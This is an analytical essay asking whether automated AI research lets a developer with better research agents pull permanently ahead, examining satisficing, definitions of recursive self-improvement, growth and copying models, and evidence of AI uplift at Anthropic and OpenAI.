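# Does automated AI research punish developers who settle for good-enough research agents?

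## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use their AI systems to help build the next generation. AI research agents are systems that carry out AI research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing improvements. Better agents should speed up research, which should in turn produce even better agents sooner. Some people therefore argue that a developer with a small lead in research agents will pull further and further ahead until its rivals can no longer catch up. On this view, a developer that declares its agents good enough and stops improving them falls behind permanently, even if it later resumes the work.

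Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each generation of research agents speeds the making of the next.
2. The effect is strong enough for a lead to grow.
3. Rivals cannot copy the gains fast enough to cancel that growth.
4. A lead that has grown in this way becomes decisive and permanent.
5. So a developer that settles for good-enough research agents falls behind for good.

The leader is the developer with the more capable systems at a given time, and a follower is a developer behind it. Premise 1 concerns a single developer, so it could hold even if nobody pulls away, since a follower's research agents speed up its work too. Premise 2 adds that being ahead raises the leader's rate of progress relative to the follower's, so that having a lead causes it to grow. This is a compounding lead, unlike a head start that merely persists, such as the gap between two runners of equal speed.

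Premise 3 is about diffusion, the spread of capabilities and methods from leader to followers through publication, imitation, staff moves, training on a rival's outputs, or theft. A leader that discovers twice as much as its follower each month may still not pull far ahead if the follower picks up most of those discoveries by the next quarter. Premise 4 is about the consequences of a lead. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest the leader's position, whatever they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's related term is "decisive strategic advantage". Calling the advantage permanent adds a claim about how long it lasts.

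Step 5 is the conclusion, but it adds the assumption that at least one capable rival does not settle. If every developer stopped at the same standard, none would fall behind.

### What a research agent does

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay of early 2026 by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes AI research as largely a grind for small gains: finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing experiments in how to train a model, and cleaning up training data. Most of this is software engineering, which is why agents can take over so much of it. Ball found them less reliable at running an experiment over several days, and weakest at coming up with interesting hypotheses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, describes one task the company gives agents. An agent receives code that trains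 a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In a more open-ended project, agents received an unsolved problem in AI safety (whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one), proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says the remaining human advantage is in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

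### Settling for good enough

In the study of decisions, settling for "good enough" is called satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The American economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. He was criticizing the textbook "economic man", who knows every option open to him, can calculate what each would bring and can rank all the results. In the earlier paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity make such calculations, or could. He proposed a method that needs less calculation, in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at the options one after another, and takes the first that is satisfactory.

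Simon's everyday example is the sale of a house. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and she may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so she sells to the first buyer who meets her price. She would rather have $25,000, but Simon showed in an appendix that to work out the best price to hold out for, she would need to know the probability of every offer she might receive on every later day. No ordinary seller knows that. In his 1956 paper, Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this behaviour. He later described the rule in terms of an aspiration level in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). The chooser forms an idea of how good an option she ought to find, and stops searching when she finds one that good.

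Simon held that the aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. So a company that raises its standard for a good-enough agent with every rival's release is satisficing in Simon's sense, but it is hardly holding back. The developer in the argument keeps its standard fixed, or at least raises it more slowly than the field advances. Its motive may also differ from the house seller's. She stops because further search would require knowledge she lacks, whereas a developer might stop, even with better agents plainly within reach, because it wants agents that its staff can still supervise.

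The argument also depends on another difference, which is that the owner sells her house once, while a developer's choice of agents is one in a series. Simon noticed that many choices come in series, where the payoff of one depends on those before it. He suggested scoring each such choice on both what it brings now and the position in which it leaves the chooser for later. A developer may be right that its present agents serve its present needs, but the argument is that it has not considered the position in which they leave it for later.

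"Satisficing" can describe an agent or the company that builds it, and either can satisfice without the other. An agent satisfices if reaching a threshold meets its goal. For example, an agent told to cut the cost of a training run by a tenth stops once it has done so. A developer satisfices if it stops improving its agents once they reach a threshold, such as being able to run a day-long experiment under supervision, and puts its effort elsewhere. A company could race to build ever stronger agents while giving each one a goal with a stopping point, or it could freeze its agents at a modest level and let them push some measure of performance as high as it will go.

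In this argument, good-enough research agents are those whose capability, autonomy or goals a developer deliberately limits once they meet a set standard. Because the argument is about the developer, a limit on goals matters only to the extent that it slows the developer's research, and it may slow research less than a limit on capability would.

### Recursive self-improvement

The loop in premise 1 is often called recursive self-improvement, but writers define the term differently. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the uses in a 2026 note. Everyone means some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. For some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, which means that the percentage rate of growth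 itself keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, at Anthropic, require full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. By that standard, they wrote in 2026, "We are not there yet." Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that a year earlier, at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-5, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that it "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", by which he meant that the previous model had helped to generate data for training the next. A good part of the apparent disagreement between these two statements is about what the term means.

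Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 applied it to a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. In AI companies in 2026, the loop instead runs through many agents, their human colleagues, automated tests and a lot of hardware, and no single program needs to modify its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

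The research literature has the same problem with terminology. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for work with quite different ambitions, including both systems that revise their own outputs and systems that do AI research.

Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speedup compounds. Premise 1 needs only the prosaic version. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and METR researchers, chose not to use the phrase as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration,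 meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

### Where the first premise comes from

Premise 1 goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, includes a version from 1959, in which Good remarks that a "good enough" machine can be used to design a better one. "Good enough" there marks the point at which the process starts. Good gives the fuller and more famous statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He opens it by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

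Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. From this he inferred that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

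The argument needs a further assumption to justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might make it only slightly better, or the next step might take a long time, and a series of ever smaller improvements would not be an explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated such an assumption and called it the proportionality thesis. As Cunningham quotes it, the thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

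Even with that assumption, Good's inference goes from premise 1 to an explosion without addressing premises 2 to 4. It compares machines with people, but the argument about competition needs a comparison between developers. An explosion might lift a leader and its follower together. It might also be easy to copy, or leave the leader far ahead for a while before improvements run out. Good's inference doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, although he had considered rival machines. Good (1962) wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. The danger he named was conflict between several machines, which is a worry about rivals that stay in contention rather than one that escapes the rest.

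### Who uses the argument

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used a form of the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay in favor of limiting the sale of advanced chips to China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the passage at length. Amodei wrote that without millions of chips, China would for a time have no models of the most powerful kind, and only the United States and its allies would have them. He saw "at least the possibility" that, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In his version the competitors are countries, and the shortage of chips serves as premise 3, since a rival that learns the leader's methods still needs hardware to use them. Anthropic had given investors a blunter forecast,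 about companies, in 2023.

Favaro and Clark (June 2026) apply parts of the argument to companies. They state premise 1 when they write that, even if Anthropic's models never acquire good judgement about which research to pursue, a conservative reading of the company's evidence would still imply "compounding acceleration", because each researcher would be steering far more work than before. They make the competitive point later, when they discuss a pause in AI development and warn that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They add that a pause by a single company would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint one. Anthropic therefore expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But inheriting a lead does not mean that the lead will grow, and Anthropic gives no reason why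 the gap between two accelerating companies should widen.

Among commentators, the article in Transformer, published shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, makes the strongest claim. It says companies "stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first" and so have strong incentives to take people out of the loop. Its account of the acceleration relies on Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, who imagines a company running thousands or millions of copies of an AI system as good as a top human researcher, with each generation designing the next. Davidson also gives a reason to take premise 3 seriously. Companies now have to release their best models because investors want to see a technical edge. Once internal systems drive most of a company's research, he suggests, the company may benefit from keeping the newest ones private, which would leave rivals less to copy.

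## When a head start grows and when it only persists

Premise 2 claims that being ahead makes a developer faster relative to its rival. Whether it is true depends mostly on how strongly better methods feed back into faster research. Economists often model that feedback with a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^E

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A developer that doubles its A can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the pace of improvement, measured as the rise in A per year. E is the feedback strength, the percentage by which the pace rises when A rises by one percent. The constant k covers everything else that drives research, such as staff and chips, and stays fixed for now.

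E is the sum of the strengths of several loops. Cunningham and colleagues include two in their baseline model. In the first, existing methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find, with no AI involved. In the second, better methods produce more capable models, which help with the research. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of the strengths of those links. Suppose a one percent rise in A adds 0.4 percent to the pace of research through the first loop. Suppose it also raises model capabilities by 0.5 percent, and each percent of capability speeds research by 0.8 percent. The second loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and E is 0.8. Research agents strengthen the last link. If better agents raised it from 0.8 to 1.4, E would rise to 1.1.

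The value 1 matters because the percentage growth rate of A is k·A^(E−1). If E is below 1, that rate falls as A rises, so progress continues but slows. If E is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If E is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and the acceleration sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, today's feedback is below this threshold but getting stronger. They also warn that E need not stay constant, so a developer's progress could accelerate for a while before the acceleration fades.

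### Two developers on the same path

If two developers have the same k and the same E, but one started six months before the other, the follower's capability grows by the same equation from the same starting point. It therefore reaches each level exactly six months after the leader's. The time lead stays at six months whatever E is, but the capability ratio depends on E.

For a worked example, set the leader's A at 1 today and its growth rate at 1.1 a year, which is about a tripling (e^1.1 is 3.0). These inputs are assumptions, though the growth rate is not outlandish. By Cunningham and colleagues' account, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. With t in years, the solutions are:

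- E = 0.5: A = (1 + 0.55t)²
- E = 1: A = e^(1.1t)
- E = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − 0.55t)²

The follower's level comes from the same formula with t − 0.5 in place of t. Dividing one by the other gives the capability ratio.

| Feedback strength | Ratio today | After 1 year | After 1.7 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| E = 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| E = 1.5 | 1.63 | 2.60 | 27 | no value |

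At E = 0.5 the ratio shrinks towards 1, and at E = 1 it stays constant. At E = 1.5 it grows without limit, but most of the growth comes late, and the ratio is still only 6.6 after a year and a half. The last cell has no value because the formula makes the leader's A infinite after 1.82 years.

These results depend on how one measures the gap. At E = 0.5 the ratio falls for four years, but the difference between the two levels grows from 0.47 to 1.68. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this problem of scale in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs improved exponentially. So two people could disagree about whether the leading developer is pulling away, even though its time lead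 is six months on any scale.

Tom Davidson makes this argument about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. If the growth rate instead rises as an economy gets larger, the larger economy grows faster and its share of the total keeps rising. Davidson's illustrative curve is the equation above with E = 2. A larger economy is further along the curve, as is a developer with a head start.

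With E above 1, the follower falls "further and further behind" as a ratio but stays exactly six months behind in time. The time lead grows only if being ahead brings the leader something extra, such as investment that buys more chips. RAND has modelled competing blocs with this kind of feedback, where the leader reinvests what it gains from deploying AI.

### Inputs that grow for both developers

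So far k has been constant, but AI companies keep adding chips. Suppose k grows on the same schedule for both developers because both buy from the same expanding supply. The follower still has to make the improvements needed to reach the leader's present level, but it makes them faster than the leader did because it makes them later, with more computing power.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper on pausing frontier AI, assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The pace that inputs support therefore doubles every year. A time lead of six months would then shrink to a little over three months after one year and to about two weeks after four. These figures are the same for every value of E, but if E is above 1, the curve may reach infinity before the four years are up.

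When E is above 1, the leader's lead still grows as a ratio, though it can shrink in months. When E is below 1, the lead shrinks by both measures.

The same distinction applies to a speedup from research agents. If both developers could buy the same agents, and their research became ten times faster on the same day, a six-month lead would shrink to 18 days. If each developer gets the speedup only from agents it has built itself, the follower gets it six months after the leader, and the lead stays at six months. Premise 2 depends on something like the second case, in which the best agents stay with the developer that made them.

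### When the follower can copy

Copying adds a force that pulls the two developers together. Let g be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio, so that g is zero when the developers are level and 0.55 when the ratio is 1.73. A simple equation for its change is:

dg/dt = Δ + (λ − δ)·g

Δ (capital delta) is a speed advantage the leader has regardless of its lead, for instance from owning more chips. λ (lambda) is the extra growth from being ahead, per unit of g. δ (small delta) is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying.

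If δ is larger than λ, the gap settles at Δ/(δ − λ). A leader with no fixed advantage would lose its lead entirely, while one with a fixed advantage, such as more chips, would keep a lead of constant size. If λ is larger than δ, a lead grows without limit and at an increasing rate.

The outcome is very sensitive to δ when δ is close to λ. Assume again that Δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 a year. With δ at 1.0, g settles at 0.4, a ratio of about 1.5. With δ at 0.6, it settles at 2, a ratio of 7.4. With δ at 0.4, it keeps growing. But if the ratio starts at 1.73, then after one year it is 1.99 with δ at 0.6 and 2.27 with δ at 0.4. An observer with a year of imperfect data would struggle to tell a lead that will level off from one that will keep growing.

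λ also depends on E. When the developers are fairly close, λ is about (E − 1) times the growth rate of A. At E = 1.5 and growth of 1.1 a year, that is 0.55 a year. Copying at that rate would by itself close about 42 percent of a gap in a year, so a follower that copied any faster could stop the ratio from widening, at least for a time. But with E above 1 the growth rate keeps rising, and λ rises with it. By the time A has quadrupled, λ has doubled to 1.1, and the follower must copy twice as fast to hold its place. Agents that speed up research might speed up imitation too, but the argument for catching up then depends on their doing so. With E below 1, λ is negative, because the leader is working on harder problems than the follower. If neither developer has a fixed advantage, the ratio then shrinks without any copying at all, and premise 3 hardly matters.

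Gan uses a similar equation but measures the gap as a difference on a capability index. The leader advances at speed ν (nu). The follower advances at speed a through its own research and also closes a share δ of the gap each month by copying. The gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader, because copying can only bring it up to where the leader already is. A slower leader is overtaken if both carry on for long enough.

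Gan's equation also shows that two followers equally far behind in time can take very different times to catch a leader that stops. In his main scenario, the follower is six months behind, closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying, and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. It reaches the leader's present level in about six months if the leader keeps moving, but takes 12 if the leader halts, because there is less and less left to copy and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slow research. A follower that also starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches a halted leader in 4.4 months. With constant speeds, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader halts.

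Growing compute also shortens the catch-up time here. If both sides in Gan's main scenario pause, the gap between them stays the same while the stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that broke the pause at once would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, compared with 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the copying rate to them, so none of these numbers is a measurement.

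A negative λ and a high δ both help followers catch up, so catching up does not by itself show that they copy the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of public model rankings, finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. This improvement is related more to how weak a developer's own previous model was than to how strong its best rival was. That suggests diminishing returns for the leader more than copying by followers, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out copying.

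Followers can also learn from one another. Davidson notes that a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the others traded among themselves, because the group with three-quarters would then grow faster. By analogy, a leading AI developer may have to outpace the pooled progress of several followers that share their methods. Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument about countries. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

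### How long one round of improvement takes

The smooth equation assumes that an improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and he shows that it decides whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. (He doubts that anyone in the field expects A literally to become infinite, since some limit would intervene first.)

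If each generation takes the same time, there is no asymptote, however large the improvements are, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if each generation adds A² to A, growth is doubly exponential (the exponent itself grows exponentially), but A is still finite on every date. The smooth equation with E = 2 would instead reach infinity at a definite date.

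To reach an asymptote, a developer would have to get through infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Times that halve with each generation do this, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If the times do shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Each generation can add the same amount to A, or even a shrinking amount, as long as the total has no limit.

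Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around its own model. Others take months, such as designing a better way to train a model from scratch, or decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress.

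Growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. In the smooth setting, one such path is dA/dt = A·log A, which also gives doubly exponential growth. In another example, from Ord, A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. A leader one month ahead on this path would have 3.2 times its rival's A after a year and 10.5 times after two. Premise 2 therefore requires only a growth rate that keeps rising as A does, not an asymptote. Ord lists a wider gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

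A minimum generation time limits how long the ratio keeps widening. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation multiplies A by a constant factor and that growth then goes through several phases. It is exponential at the speed of human researchers, then accelerates as AI takes over and the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some ceiling. Two developers six months apart on such a path would start with a ratio of 1.73, if the growth rate is 1.1 a year. The ratio would widen during the acceleration and then hold steady at e^5.5, or about 245, if growth at machine speed were ten times as fast. After the leader levelled off, the follower would arrive near the same ceiling six months later, and the ratio would fall back towards 1. The lead would compound and be huge for a while, but it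 would be permanent only if the leader used the interval to do something its rival could not undo.

Ord also warns that although a value of E above 1 over some period is evidence for explosive growth, nobody can tell from a finite stretch of data whether the growth will continue. That depends on what happens at levels of A that no developer has reached.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) keeps the smooth equation but adds a delay, τ (tau), assumed to be half a year, between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. It measures feedback with a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Here a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets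 harder. When R is above 1, a small gain produces a larger one in later cycles. R passes 1 at the same point as E does.

The delay doesn't change this threshold, but it prevents a small gain from growing faster than ln(R)/τ, however many chips and researchers a developer adds. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, that limit is about 0.81 a year. The same limit applies to a small lead between two otherwise identical developers, so the logarithm of their ratio would take at least ten months to double. In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips speed up progress without changing R, so a well-funded leader can move very fast without having a compounding lead.

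Burtsev then lets gains pass between developers, and finds that the field can be self-amplifying even when no single developer is. If each unit of improvement at a developer leads to 0.7 units in its own next round and 0.4 units in its rival's, neither developer could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Gains that both share multiply by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each round, so the pair accelerates. The difference between them multiplies by only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it shrinks. Premise 1 therefore holds here, but premise 2 fails. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, an open field takes 2.8 years to get from his threshold for general AI to the one for superintelligence, while a field of closed laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though he gives the open field a fifth less research effort.

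### A lead shorter than one generation

A head start doesn't compound within a single model generation. Suppose that a new model takes six months to develop and the leader is two months ahead. The leader has the newer model for two months. Then the follower finishes its equivalent, and they are level for four months until the leader's next model is ready. The leader starts and finishes each cycle two months before the follower. One failed training run by the leader, or a slightly shorter cycle for the follower, would be enough to reverse the order.

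Such a lead becomes more valuable if the cycle gets shorter, because the ratio depends on the time lead divided by the generation time. Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the digital researchers now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years. A follower six months behind starts with a delay of a quarter of one generation. When the leader reaches the asymptote at the end of the fourth year, the follower has completed only three doublings. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the six-month lead is never worth more than two doublings, a ratio of four.

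Ord suggests that governments might require frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training models from scratch. Training is hard to speed up, and Davidson's rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much training every generation anew would slow the acceleration at a company that has fully automated its AI research. In the note's spreadsheet model, training runs initially take either 100 or 30 days. Starting from 100-day runs, the acceleration lasts about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the parameters are very extreme. Starting from 30-day runs, it lasts about twice as long, and more than seven months. On those figures, a follower six months behind would begin its own acceleration before the leader's ended, but one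 a year behind might not.

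## How much AI agents speed up AI research now

Research agents speed up some parts of AI research, so premise 1 holds at least in a weak form. It is less clear whether the speedup is large enough to push the feedback strength E above 1. An outside review found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A calibration from September 2026 puts E below 1, but one plausible change to its inputs would reverse that result.

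### The loop in three terms

To estimate the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues follow one trip round the loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort raises efficiency again. Research effort here combines human staff, experiment compute and inference compute, which is the computing power that runs finished models (in this case as research agents). The acceleration sustains itself if:

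return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by one percent. It already includes how existing methods affect the difficulty of finding the next improvement, which was a separate loop in the sum for E. The product, P, is therefore a different number from E, but both pass 1 at the same point. In the earlier example, the loops without AI and through AI were both 0.4, so E was 0.8 and P is 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67. Better agents then raised the AI loop to 0.7, which raises E to 1.1 and P to 1.17.

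Existing data allow a rough estimate of two of the three terms. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. They set the return at 1 because research staff and experiment compute have also roughly tripled each year.

To estimate how much capability rises with efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They use e because the model works in natural logarithms. They assume that equal gains in efficiency and compute raise capability equally, so they use 6.5 for both.

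There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining term, which is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, this term would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point, for the condition to hold. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, are one point apart. If adopting Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than 15 percent more productive, the condition would hold there.

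### From a fourfold uplift to 9 percent

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the missing term from reports by Anthropic's staff. They start in February 2025, when the company released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between the two models Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, meaning they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. A factor of four spread evenly over 16 points is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point, which makes P about 0.56. The uplift would have had to be about twelvefold to average 15 percent per point.

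The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such an estimate and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation also pairs an uplift from Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

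Research effort also rises by less than staff output does, because staff are only one part of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. If staff also have a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold uplift in their output raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6. That is 3 percent per point, and P would be about 0.2.

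But the return to research may be higher than 1. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent figure would exceed it, with P at about 1.2. Two of these researchers, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the link between more capable models and faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

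They also expect effort to become more responsive to capability. An average over 16 points treats every point as equally useful, but the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped OpenAI's researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The last few points may therefore be worth more than 9 percent each, even if the first few were worth almost nothing.

A second way of estimating the response also suggests that it is rising. This method multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents by the value of one more point of capability. Work from 2023 implies that one more point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more agents. At 30 percent, a developer that spends a tenth of its research budget on running agents would gain about 3 percent per point, and it would need to spend about half its budget that way to reach 15 percent. No laboratory publishes this share,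 but it seems to be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories for figures that would narrow the range. The training compute of models since 2024 would show how fast efficiency is growing. A breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and running agents would improve the estimates of the return to research and the response of effort. They also want to know what share of technical advances came from AI. The ideal evidence for the missing term would be a randomised trial measuring how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

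### Code, tasks and who does the work

Most figures that developers publish about automation measure activity, which is easier to count than progress. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality.

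OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not be the only cause of the increase.

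A large speedup in one step of research can produce only a modest speedup overall. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole process. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project and becomes eight times as fast. The project would then take 56 percent of its former time, making it 1.8 times as fast, and even instant code would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

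Finished tasks are a closer measure of progress than lines of code. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents did on real requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents produced.

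Anthropic's tests show the largest gains where an agent can measure its own success. In one test, Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training.

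Anthropic's project in which agents studied how weak models can supervise strong ones also had a clear score. The scale ran from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's performance, to 100 percent, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

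Choosing what to try next has no such score, so Anthropic tested it indirectly. It picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the AI had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. These cases favour the AI because the person's choice was always poor. On 127 other moments where the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is informative, but the 64 percent does not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

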